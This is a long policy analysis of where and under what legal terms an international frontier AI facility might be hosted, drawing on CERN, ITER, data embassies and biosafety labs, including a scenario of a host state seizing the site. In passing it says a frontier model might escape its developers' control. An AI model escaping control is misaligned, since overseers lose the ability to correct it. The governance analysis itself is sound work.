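The Centre for Future Generations proposes housing staff and computers in separate places. Staff would work at one hub in a well-connected city with plenty of AI talent, and the computers would be housed on one to five campuses. The campuses would need space, good network connections and a steady supply of clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. The Centre compares this to the United States, where much of the talent is in California and many data centres are in Arizona.

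In their follow-up, Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping sensitive work in one central facility and spreading less sensitive programmes across partner institutions. This would let more countries benefit without members having to compromise on the central facility's location. The EU's smaller AI Factories illustrate the temptation to compromise. *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, found that most were outside the leading AI hubs and that they failed to take advantage of Europe's best energy conditions. Distance from talent is easier to work around than poor energy conditions because, as CEPS (2025) pointed out a month later, developers can train models remotely.

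### How CERN came to Geneva

Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland each offered CERN a site. The Dutch proposed the Arnhem area, and Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics, says the bid had a serious chance. The provisional council chose Geneva at a meeting in Amsterdam in October 1952. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to the city's central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already there. According to Genève internationale's *CERN*, a history of the site, the other three governments withdrew their bids at the last minute, and France was quite happy with a French-speaking city. Copenhagen housed the theoretical work while Geneva prepared for construction.

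In Geneva, the local section of the Swiss Workers' Party collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative against the CERN laboratory, and Swiss communists objected that the Soviet Union had no part in it. Other opponents feared dangerous emissions, bombing in a future war and, above all, the loss of Swiss neutrality, according to *Le CERN s'installe à Meyrin*, a local history by the Ville de Meyrin, the commune where CERN stands. Supporters replied that the research would have no military purpose and that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city. In June 1953 Geneva's voters rejected the initiative by 16,539 votes to 7,332, and Switzerland signed the CERN convention the following month.

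Supporters of a frontier AI facility could not offer the same reassurance, because its model weights would be secret and its models would have military uses whether or not the members wanted them. Fears of attack and lost neutrality would be more reasonable in Singapore today than they were in Geneva in 1953, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss how the host's population would consent.

Hosting cost Switzerland little. The canton and the federal government set aside 30 hectares of empty land at Meyrin. The federal government also promised 4.5 million of the 120 million Swiss francs needed for buildings and equipment, plus 3.8 per cent of the operating budget. That share was barely larger than the 3.65 per cent of the costs that the Netherlands, a losing bidder, had pledged. Swiss companies also supplied much of the equipment.

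### What Europe paid for ITER

The contest for ITER was longer and much more expensive. By December 2003 two sites remained: Cadarache in southern France, already a large energy research centre, and Rokkasho in northern Japan, long a site for nuclear industry. The six members were evenly split. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reported that China and Russia supported the European site, while South Korea and the United States supported the Japanese one. Experts argued about earthquakes and about moving huge components roughly 100 kilometres from the nearest industrial port to Cadarache.

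Each side tried to win over a member from the other, although a four-to-two vote would have been a poor start for a project that depended on all six. In November 2004 Europe suggested it could build the reactor with China and Russia alone. By ITER's own account, this was partly a threat and partly a real prospect, and it had a sobering effect. The members agreed on Cadarache on 28 June 2005, eighteen months after their first ministerial meeting on the question. According to Yasuo Shimomura, ITER's team leader at the time, Japan gave way because it wanted the project to go ahead and feared the damage from further delay.

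Japan received a great deal in return. European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006) lists the main terms:

- Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into related fusion projects in Japan.
- Europe would transfer to Japanese suppliers part of its own construction work, equal to about 10 per cent of the total cost.
- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.
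- Japan could have more staff than its 10 per cent contribution would justify.

Under the deal that placed ITER in France, Japanese companies would receive 20 per cent of the production contracts, half of them at Europe's expense, and Japan could provide 20 per cent of the scientific staff, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device*. The deal also allowed some headquarters functions to move to Japan, and Europe promised to support Japan as the site of a later demonstration reactor, according to Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France*. ITER's first two directors-general were Japanese.

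Europe also agreed to pay five times as much of the construction costs as any other member, and in exchange it got the site. During construction, Europe has three of the nine votes on ITER's council, and a decision requires six when the members cannot reach consensus. The other six members can therefore outvote the host, except on matters that require unanimity or concern compliance with the host's regulations.

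A contest over an AI site would probably resemble ITER's more than CERN's. Japan had to be compensated for losing the ITER site because two other members had supported its bid and the project needed its money and industry. The Netherlands would have similar leverage over an allied AI project through its lithography machines, and South Korea through its memory chips. A losing bidder could ask for a second campus, a guaranteed share of inference compute, orders for its chip companies or the post of director.

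Delay would also cost more in AI than it did in fusion. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, the same eighteen-month delay would nearly quadruple the cost of catching up with the frontier. Forethought's plan at least sets the American share in the treaty, which settles the largest dispute before the bidding starts.

### Power and land

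In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that a competitive facility in 2026 would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips. The equipment would draw 470 megawatts, and the Centre's allowance for cooling and other overheads brings the total to almost 590 megawatts at full load. At the 80 per cent utilisation the Centre assumes, the facility would use about 4.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

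The Centre's facility would use around 7 per cent of the electricity Singapore currently consumes. Singapore makes nearly all of its electricity from imported natural gas, and from 2019 to 2022 its government paused approvals for new data centres because they used so much power and land. In 2024 the government counted 1.4 gigawatts of existing data-centre capacity and promised at least 300 megawatts more, well short of what the facility would need. It has since set aside land on Jurong Island for a data-centre park of up to 700 megawatts, so Singapore could probably host the facility if it gave it most of the new park.

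A facility in Singapore would have little room to expand. The Centre cites reports of a planned American supercomputer that would draw 5 gigawatts, more than half of Singapore's peak demand. CERN also outgrew its original site, but it could extend across the border into France under an agreement that Genève internationale dates to 1967. Singapore's nearest equivalent would be expanding into the Malaysian state of Johor, which already has many large data centres. That would bring in a second host state and weaken the case for one secure site under one stable government.

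France has far more electricity to spare. In 2024 it exported about 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, over twenty times the facility's annual needs, and most of its generation is nuclear. One possible location is Fouju, south-east of Paris, where investors announced plans in 2025 for an AI campus of up to 1.4 gigawatts, almost three times the equipment load in the Centre's estimate. The campus would be close to many AI researchers. France is also attracting investment on the necessary scale. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Japanese company SoftBank planned to spend up to €75 billion on data centres there.

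Fouju would suit a European or bridge-power project better than it would suit MAGIC, because France is a nuclear-armed member of NATO and hardly neutral. The investors at Fouju include Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, so the bridge-power partnership would have to buy the site or make an exception to its rule on foreign-owned compute. A SoftBank site might satisfy the rule if Japan joined.

A country with enough electricity may still be slow to connect a new facility to the grid. The Fouju developers planned to open their first buildings in 2028, three years after the announcement, and a project starting now would also have to wait for permits and high-voltage lines. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed an EU regulation that would require member states to create special compute zones, with faster and more uniform rules on data centres, energy and security. A joint facility could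 also take over a site that already has a connection, which is the most practical argument for a network of existing data centres.

Existing European sites are small, however. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. Each Gigafactory would have the equivalent of at least 100,000, according to interface, a European technology think tank. The EU opened a call for seven Gigafactories in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), two more than Abecassis and colleagues had expected.

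Seven Gigafactories at the minimum size would provide 700,000 H100 equivalents. The Centre's single facility would have roughly 900,000, because each of its 400,000 chips is a little more than twice as powerful as an H100. Even if the EU built all seven and reserved them for one project, which it does not plan to do, they would provide less compute than the Centre thought necessary for 2026.

### Chips and export licences

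Whichever site the members choose, they will need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that sufficient computing power in practice means US-produced chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The partnership could place all its data centres outside the United States and still need the US government's permission to equip them.

The United States has already tried to decide how much AI compute each country may have. In January 2025 it issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners, including France, import advanced chips without a national limit. Singapore was in a middle group, whose members could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 unless they qualified for more. The Centre's facility would have needed about eighteen times that many. Poland and Portugal were also in the middle group, so a network across the EU would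 have faced different limits in different member states.

The US government abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. But a site can take years to plan and build, and the licensing rules can change several times before it opens. In January 2026, for instance, the government began case-by-case review of applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Its policy had been to refuse such sales. Members would need a long-term supply commitment from the United States, ideally in the founding treaty, before they chose a site.

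Chinese membership would make American permission to export advanced chips to the facility much harder to get. US rules issued in October 2023 require a licence to send such chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a data centre elsewhere. It is unclear how the United States would treat an international body that China partly owned. Building the facility in Singapore, which has good relations with both countries, would not settle the matter, because the American government would still be deciding whether to equip a laboratory where Chinese scientists worked. The neutral site proposed for MAGIC would therefore work only if the United States supported the whole project, and its neutrality would then matter mainly for persuading China.

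### One site or several

A single site is easier to guard than several because it has only one perimeter and the most sensitive data need never leave it. Each extra site adds staff, buildings and communication links that a spy could exploit. If five sites each held a full copy of the model weights, and each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10 per cent. In practice the sites would not be equally secure, and a capable attacker would look for the weakest.

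Brundage observes that today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure, so building even one large, secure site would be an achievement. He leaves open whether his coalition would use one location or several. Companies might share power and guards at a joint campus while keeping their own chips, and the coalition might later spread some training runs over several data centres. He lists secure communication between locations among the problems to solve first.

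Distance also slows training. In the standard method, groups of chips work on different data and then combine their results before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange between two sites would involve about 2 terabytes. Sending that over a terabit-per-second link would take 16 seconds, which is far too long to repeat at every step. Engineers can reduce the delay with faster links or less frequent exchanges. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023, on small models, that sites could communicate 500 times less often with little loss of quality.

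The proposals disagree about how much the remaining penalty for spreading compute across sites matters. The Centre for Future Generations thinks spreading computers over every participating country would be unacceptably inefficient, and accepts at most five campuses with very fast links between them. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep only a marginal performance advantage. They cite a Franco-British project in which computing centres contribute to shared training while keeping their own data, although that is a long way from training a frontier model.

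Whether the facility could be split across several sites depends partly on the work it does. A single very large training run is the hardest to spread across distant sites. Experiments, fine-tuning, inference and much of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, can run separately at each site. Petropoulos and colleagues noted in 2025 that progress had come to depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide among sites than the methods of 2023 were. Several large campuses therefore look technically reasonable, but a small data centre in every member state does not.

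Splitting the facility across several sites would make it harder to destroy. If MAGIC did all its work in one place, a single attack, earthquake or long power cut could stop it, and Singapore is too small to put much distance between its data centres. Forethought suggests that some countries might threaten strikes on data centres if the United States pursued AGI alone. A facility that both superpowers had joined would be a less likely target, but it would still need protection from countries that stayed out and members that left.

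The hardest problem is the host's leverage. Brundage argues that where AI systems are located is a separate question from who directs them, so members could concentrate the machines in one place and still share control. He points to CERN and to regulated electricity monopolies. Neither comparison is very close, because Switzerland would gain little by seizing an accelerator, and an electricity company answers to a government that can enforce the rules. The host of a frontier AI facility might gain a decisive advantage by seizing it, and the other members would have no court or police force that could take it back.

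Spreading the computers across several sites reduces a host's leverage only if the other sites can continue without the one they lose. Each site would need access to the model weights and enough compute to do useful work, and the extra copies of the weights would increase the risk of theft. The members would have to decide whether they feared the host or outside thieves more. Dividing the encryption keys among the members could ease this choice, but a host might still keep running a model that the members had already unlocked.

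The Centre's upper limit of five campuses would be a reasonable compromise for a project whose members trust one another fairly well. If the compute were divided equally, each campus would need about 94 megawatts for its equipment, which Singapore could supply, and losing one campus would leave 80 per cent of the compute. In 2024 the Centre thought that a campus of this size could train a model to match those then in development. Later models have needed more compute, so today the campuses would have to be larger or train models jointly.

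The partners in Forethought's proposal would be less equal, because half of the computers would be in the United States. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the total, and no ally could keep up by itself with the United States after a split. They would be safer putting their half in one or two campuses large enough to train a frontier model without American help. But a host country would gain leverage over the other allies as well as the United States, and those allies would probably expect compensation, as Japan did in 2005.

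## What the host state agrees to and what it keeps

An international organisation has no territory of its own, so the host country's police, courts, tax offices and regulators have power over everything on its premises, except where the host has agreed not to use that power. The host makes these promises in a host agreement, which is a treaty with the organisation. CERN has host agreements with Switzerland and France, and ITER has one with France. For an AI facility, the most important terms would cover how far the host may inspect the work, stop it or take it over.

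### CERN's agreement with Switzerland

CERN and Switzerland signed their agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955), in June 1955. In the first of its 31 short articles, Switzerland recognises CERN as a legal person, so CERN can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

CERN's land and buildings are inviolable, so no Swiss official may enter them without the director-general's express consent. The same protection covers its archives and every document it owns or holds. Model weights would probably count as documents, but it would be wise to name them in an AI agreement.

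CERN is also immune from lawsuits unless its council waives the immunity. No public authority may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Under Forethought's plan, companies would build AGI under contract. With the same wording, chips that belonged to the international body would be protected even inside a contractor's data centre, but the contractor's own buildings, chips and employees would not be.

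Complete immunity could leave suppliers and injured visitors without a remedy, so CERN must provide another way to settle private disputes. Its staff are immune only for official acts. The director-general must lift a staff member's immunity when that immunity obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm CERN.

CERN pays no tax on its buildings or equipment, though it pays for public services. Its foreign staff pay no Swiss tax on their salaries. Tax exemptions for an AI facility would involve much larger sums. Petropoulos and colleagues expect their European facility to spend about €25 billion on data centres in its first three years. At the French rate of 20 per cent, value-added tax could add €5 billion if the facility had to pay it and could not claim it back.

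Switzerland must make entry easy for representatives of member states, whatever its relations with those states, and for people of any nationality whom CERN invites. Its usual limits on immigration do not apply to them. Few governments would sign such a clause for a frontier AI laboratory, where any foreign researcher might be a spy. But if the host could refuse visas freely, it could decide which members had staff at the site. Switzerland kept the right to call up its own citizens at CERN for military service, except for a short list of people both sides agree to exempt.

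If CERN and Switzerland disagree over their agreement, either can take the dispute to a three-member tribunal. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the president. Either side can also ask to revise the agreement and, if the talks fail, end it with two years' notice. At an AI facility, that notice period would be half the average working life of the chips, which Petropoulos and colleagues put at four years.

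Switzerland's largest reservation in its agreement with CERN is the right to take all useful precautions for its own security. The government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on ways to protect CERN's interests, but it can act without waiting for CERN's consent. This clause has done little harm to CERN, which publishes its results and does no military work, but a government could apply the same clause to almost anything that happened in a frontier AI laboratory.

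### A site across a border

CERN signed a similar agreement with France in 1965, when it expanded across the border onto 40 hectares of leased French land. It soon needed far more space for a new accelerator, and France promised another 411 hectares and Switzerland 70, according to a report to the French Senate (Taittinger 1972, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). The revised agreement of 1972 extended CERN's legal status from the leased land to all of France and brought the French terms closer to the Swiss ones to avoid awkward differences. France limited inviolability to buildings, enclosed land and underground installations, and the Swiss Federal Council adopted the same reading in 1973. France also reserved the right to protect its own security, so either host can now interrupt CERN's work on security grounds.

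The two governments divided their powers in a separate convention, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own part of the site, and its officials normally act only there. In an emergency, police investigating a crime on their own side may cross the border to arrest a suspect or seize evidence, but they must hand either over to local officers and may use their weapons only in self-defence. If either country ends its agreement with CERN, the convention ends on the same day.

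For decades, CERN followed different radiation rules in France and Switzerland, although its accelerators cross the border underground and are technically a single installation. A joint agreement replaced these rules in September 2011. Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its council, CERN writes one set of safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The authorities visit the site on dates agreed with CERN, and either government may ask CERN to suspend operations for reasons of national security.

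Contractors had a similar problem with labour law. Since 2014, CERN has estimated in advance which country will host most of the work under each cross-border contract, and that country's main labour rules then apply to the whole job. CERN now lists nine agreements and leases that deal with its two host states.

An AI project with campuses in several countries would face the same difficulty as CERN, because each host's regulator could halt a training run shared between campuses, and each might require different tests first. The founders could adopt CERN's solution from the start, with a single set of safety rules that every host's regulator certifies. CERN and its hosts took more than forty years to agree on one.

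### ITER and French safety law

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, signed the ITER Agreement on Europe's behalf, so France is the host state without being a direct party. The ITER Organization therefore needed a separate headquarters agreement with France, which the two signed in November 2007. The French text is in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008). Most of the privileges resemble CERN's. ITER's premises are inviolable, France may not confiscate its property, and its staff need no work or residence permits.

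The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires ITER to obey French law on health, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection against malicious acts. ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty.

ITER's premises are inviolable, but France can still inspect them. The two sides agree in advance on a minimum and maximum number of inspections, some unannounced. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten a year. The director-general counts as having consented to all of these, and to any follow-up visits until ITER has fixed the problems found. If ITER breaks the rules and the two sides cannot agree on a remedy in time, the French authorities may impose protective measures. In an emergency they may order ITER to stop operating, and if the danger is serious and imminent they may do so without delay.

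France can shut ITER down but cannot take it over. An AI agreement would need to make the same distinction, which CERN's broad security clause does not. A host has good reason to want the power to stop a dangerous training run on its territory, but stopping a run does not require the power to keep the model.

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, has used its licensing power over ITER. In November 2013, it made the start of reactor assembly a "hold point", a stage that ITER could not pass without permission. ITER applied for permission in February 2021, and ASN replied on 25 January 2022 in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat*. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*, ASN refused to let ITER weld together the first two sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, a step considered irreversible.

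According to the ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ASN wanted more evidence that the concrete slab under the reactor could carry the load in extreme conditions, that radiation protection would be adequate, and that the welding would work on sections whose dimensions were slightly wrong. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) reported that the sections weighed 440 tons each and that their welding surfaces did not line up. ASN asked for a completely new file with the finalised design.

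ITER lowered the first section of its vacuum vessel into the reactor pit in May 2022 and removed it in 2023 for repairs, under checks by ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator. Assembly was under way by April 2026, when the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure rules based on fission reactors, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026).

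One national regulator had stopped a central part of a project belonging to seven partners, and the other six could not outvote it. But its concern about the vessel was justified, and ITER had known about the hold point for eight years. An AI host could similarly require its permission before any training run above a certain size. It would be harder to show that a refusal was fair, though, because tests for dangerous AI are much less settled than ASN's method of comparing measurements of steel and concrete with an approved design. Other members might suspect the host of delaying a run for political reasons, and they would have little evidence either way.

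France and ITER can each force the other into arbitration over the headquarters agreement. Disputes among ITER's members go to consultation and mediation, with arbitration only if the parties agree to it. The main agreement lasts 35 years and can be extended by up to ten. Any member except the host may withdraw after the first ten years. At the end, France receives the radioactive reactor and a fund to dismantle it. The host of an AI facility might instead inherit a working data centre and a frontier model, so an AI treaty would have to specify who gets the chips and the weights when it expires.

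### What the AI proposals specify

The AI proposals contain very little about the host state's obligations or the powers it would keep. Forethought's draft treaty gives the international body ownership of the models, but it has no host agreement and no clauses on immunity, applicable law, disputes between members or withdrawal. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, apparently under ordinary American law.

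Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral host for MAGIC but set out no legal terms for it. Brundage leaves his coalition's legal status open. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base their laboratory on an international convention, but its terms with the host would still need to be negotiated. Goldstein and Salib's merged company and Belfield's public-private partnership would have no immunity unless governments granted it. The bridge-power partnership would need an agreement with each country hosting one of its core facilities.

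A first sketch can understandably leave out these terms, because they depend on who the host is. But the host's bargaining position is weakest before the other members choose it. Once the members had spent billions of euros on a site, they would find it much harder to ask for inviolable premises or a tribunal.

### An EU Joint Undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations has looked most closely at legal form. It asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing models, including CERN, Euratom and the European Research Council. The best fit was a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can set up for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

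Petropoulos and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a Joint Undertaking. It can take money from the EU, national governments and companies. It can develop commercial products as well as do research, and its governing board can decide to share profits among the members. It can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. That figure slightly understates the start-up time, because the Commission ran EuroHPC until September 2020, almost two years after its creation.

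The case for a Joint Undertaking is weaker on pay. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and struggled to find specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a Joint Undertaking can offer competitive salaries, and blame EuroHPC for choosing restrictive conditions. But the regulation that governs EuroHPC applies the EU's civil-service rules to its staff, so the member states' ministers, who adopt such regulations, would have to agree to different terms for AI researchers.

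The legal chapter of the Centre's plan does not discuss immunities or the host's consent. EU law would cover some of this. The protocol on the EU's privileges makes the EU's premises inviolable and exempt from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, and the EU normally extends these protections to Joint Undertakings. If a member state breaks the rules, the EU's Court of Justice can rule against it without needing its consent in each case, whereas ITER's members have no such court.

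A Joint Undertaking would still need an agreement with its host. Europe contributes to ITER through a Joint Undertaking in Barcelona. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007), which founded it, has separate articles on immunities, the court's jurisdiction and a host agreement. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state, so an EU host could make much the same argument as Switzerland could at CERN.

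The form would suit the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada least, although the Centre wants all three as founders. EU ministers could amend the founding regulation without these countries' votes, whereas ITER's treaty can be amended only if every party approves. The three countries' membership would also depend on their wider relations with the EU. After 2020, disputes over other matters kept the United Kingdom out of the EU's main research programme for three years and Switzerland for four. The EU's protocol has no force outside the EU, so a campus in Canada would still need a treaty with Canada.

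A Joint Undertaking is therefore a sensible way to start a mainly European project quickly, but it would be a poor basis for an equal partnership with countries outside the EU. The founders could begin with a Joint Undertaking and negotiate a treaty while it built the first data centre, much as Intelsat's founders put off their permanent terms. In that case, the countries outside the EU should insist on a deadline for the treaty and a right to withdraw their money if it was missed.

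### Data embassies

Some governments already place sensitive computers abroad under special legal protection. Estonia, which feared losing its government records in an invasion or a cyberattack, signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies in a data centre there, an arrangement known as a data embassy. The rooms are inviolable, much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

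A host can also offer protection through its own legislation. Under a 2018 law in Bahrain, data that foreign customers store in its data centres can remain subject to the law and courts of the customer's country. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 under which data centres on its territory could operate wholly or partly under foreign law. Such laws are quicker to arrange than treaties, but the host can repeal them on its own.

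A data embassy combines foreign ownership, inviolable rooms and expensive computers, but its legal form may not carry over directly to a joint facility. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg works partly because Luxembourg would gain so little by breaking the agreement. The stored files are copies, and Estonia can encrypt them and keep the key at home. If Luxembourg seized the machines, it would get ordinary servers and unreadable data, and Estonia could make another copy.

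At a training site, the chips have to work on the weights, which gives whoever controls the machines many more chances to access the weights. The chips are also valuable because a host could wipe them and train its own model. If the host seized most of the members' computing power, the members could not replace it for years.

A host would also have more reason to interfere with an AI facility than with a data embassy. A copy of Estonia's land register poses no danger to Luxembourg's public, so Luxembourg's government can promise never to look inside the embassy that holds it. A frontier model might escape its developers' control or help someone build a weapon, and no responsible government would give up all right to inspect the facility where it was made. An AI facility would therefore need to allow limited inspections, as ITER does, rather than exclude the host as an embassy can.

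Data embassies could still be useful for backups. The members could store encrypted copies of the weights in two or three countries other than the host. A backup would not replace the lost computers, but it would prevent the host from becoming the only country with the model.

### If the host took the site

Suppose a training run in the American half of Forethought's project produces a system that can do most AI research. The US government declares an emergency, sends federal officers to the data centres, orders the foreign staff out and tells the American contractor to keep the model running. The government has also got past the shutdown switches and divided keys intended to prevent this.

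The other members would probably take legal action first. Forethought's draft has no host agreement like CERN's, but if the project had one, the seizure would almost certainly violate it. The United States would reply that it was taking precautions for its own security. A standing tribunal could perhaps hear the case within days, but it could not enforce its order. Under ITER's rules for disputes between members, mediation alone could take ninety days, and the United States could then refuse arbitration.

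The United States has been in a similar dispute as host of the United Nations. In December 1987, Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. The International Court of Justice ruled the following April that the United States had to accept arbitration under its treaty with the UN, but the government refused. In June, six months after the law passed, a federal judge in New York ruled that it did not apply to the mission, and the mission stayed open. The host's own court protected the treaty, but the judge relied on Congress not having clearly overridden it, which Congress could do under American law.

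International courts can act faster, though governments may ignore them. In December 1979, the International Court of Justice took sixteen days to order Iran to release the American embassy staff it was holding. Iran held most of them for another thirteen months. The EU's Court of Justice would have more leverage over an EU host, but it could not retake a building either. When it ordered Poland to stop work at a coal mine in May 2021, Poland kept mining and refused to pay the resulting fines, and the Commission eventually deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds. A penalty of that size would do little to deter a government that believed it had AGI.

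Control over electricity would help the host more than the other members. The American authorities could cut the power to prevent departing staff from deleting the weights, then restore it when they were ready. Canada, one of the founders, could stop exporting electricity, but it supplies only about 1 per cent of what the United States uses, and many new AI data centres have their own gas turbines. Forethought's long list of threats that allies could make against the United States does not include cutting off electricity.

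An embargo on chips would do more damage, but much later. The seized data centres would already have their chips, and those chips might have several years of use left. The Netherlands could stop delivering and servicing lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold the memory that most AI chips need. American chip production might suffer within months. The embargo would not affect the seized model in the first days, and the model might by then be helping to design substitutes.

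Withdrawing foreign experts might not work either. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which was mostly French- and British-owned, in July 1956 and occupied its offices the same evening. Britain and France froze Egyptian assets, and in September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out. Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits. Britain and France then invaded, withdrew under American pressure, and never got the canal back. The United States would be in a stronger position than Egypt, because the company running the model would probably be American and have many American employees.

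Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States would have enough votes to stop the international body from acting against it. A clause barring members from voting on their own violations would fix this, and the allies should ask for it before they sign.

The allies could still act as individual governments, by freezing American assets or closing their markets. International law permits such countermeasures if they are proportionate, but each government would have to decide within days whether to start an economic war with its main military ally. The allies would have no clear legal right to strike the data centres, because a government that takes over buildings on its own territory has not launched an armed attack. They would also be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

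The remedy most likely to work in the first days is for the allies to run the same model at a similar scale on the other half of the computers. They would need an up-to-date copy of the weights that they could unlock without American consent. Forethought's draft guarantees them the computers but not such a copy. The treaty could require the project to send each new version of the model abroad before American staff tested or used it.

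A smaller host would take a much greater risk by seizing the facility. If Singapore seized MAGIC's only site, the United States could stop selling it chips at once. A clause like ITER's, under which no member has to transfer equipment against its own export controls, would make that lawful. Singapore also depends on imported gas and foreign trade, and it relies on other countries for much of its security. It could run the model for days or weeks before these pressures forced it to stop, but its government would know that both the United States and China opposed it.

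## Who may work at the site

The staff of a joint facility would learn how its models work and how to build them, and many would eventually take that knowledge home. The members would have to agree on whom to hire, who should vet them and how much staff could tell their own governments. To be legitimate, a worldwide facility needs researchers from many countries, but each additional government makes secrecy harder to keep.

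### MAGIC's rules

Hausenloy and colleagues propose strict rules for staff. MAGIC would select researchers based on their expertise in AI, conflicts of interest and security checks, and would balance nationalities "as possible". Staff would work in separate groups, each knowing only its own part of the project. They would have to pass strict background checks and then accept "lifestyle monitoring", which, judging by the paper's example from nuclear facilities, would cover their finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. They would also sign secrecy agreements, and could go to prison for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left.

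An international organisation cannot imprison anyone, so each member would have to make a breach of MAGIC's secrecy a crime under its own law. Euratom's founding treaty requires each member state to treat a leak of Euratom's secrets as an offence against its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute offenders within its jurisdiction if another member state or the Commission asks. MAGIC could copy that wording, although a government might be reluctant to prosecute a scientist who had leaked to its own intelligence service.

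The non-compete clauses would achieve less. California, where many of the likely recruits live, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872. The clauses would hardly matter within MAGIC's member states, because the ban on frontier training would leave no rival project to join. The main danger would be a researcher moving to a country outside the ban, where no court would enforce the contract.

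Hausenloy and colleagues write that recruiting from the whole world would be ideal in theory, but preventing misuse may require a narrower choice. They propose bringing as many countries as possible into the ban on frontier training while admitting far fewer to the most advanced research. They expect countries to join despite this limit, for the economic benefits and greater safety. MAGIC would screen its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

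A country outside the inner group would give up frontier training and then rely on other countries' scientists to tell it whether MAGIC's models were safe and whether anyone was misusing them. That is a lot to accept, though small states might agree because they could not build such models themselves. China and the United States would surely insist on places for their own people, and once they had those places, India, France and Japan would ask for the same.

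The proposal also leaves open who would do the vetting. If one government checked everybody, it could veto any appointment. NATO avoids this by having each member clear its own nationals to a common standard, and the other members accept those clearances. The weakness of that system became obvious in 2008, when Estonia arrested Herman Simm for spying for Russia. Simm, a former head of security at the Estonian defence ministry, had been in charge of protecting NATO secrets in Estonia. A joint facility might do better if each member cleared its own candidates and a small multinational security office could reject them, with reasons and a right of appeal.

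### The Biosafety Level 4 comparison

Cass-Beggs and colleagues use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as a model for both decision-making and operating rules. These laboratories have the highest level of containment and handle viruses such as Ebola and Marburg, which had no vaccines when the National Academies published *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012). Cass-Beggs and colleagues discuss separately how to prevent unauthorised access and leaks.

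In the United States, anyone who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI security risk assessment. The law does not ban foreigners in general, but it excludes nationals of the few countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. It also excludes people with serious criminal records, among others. For agents such as Ebola, the laboratory must also judge a person's suitability before granting access and keep reviewing it afterwards.

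Some of these checks are already used across borders. The National Academies described laboratories in Asia, at the second-highest containment level, where staff had to pass the FBI's assessment to gain access. In Thailand, local police also checked them where possible. Freezers had fingerprint locks, only three people had access, and auditors checked the samples every three months. An AI facility could apply similar rules to the few people able to copy a complete set of weights.

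Vetting has failed even in these laboratories. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American microbiologist who had worked for decades at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial. In 2019 Canada removed two scientists from its only Level 4 laboratory, in Winnipeg, and Canadian intelligence later concluded that one of them had hidden close ties to Chinese institutions. Both were Canadian citizens with security clearances, and prosecutors have not charged either of them. Admitting only citizens would not have stopped any of these people, though continuous monitoring might have caught them earlier.

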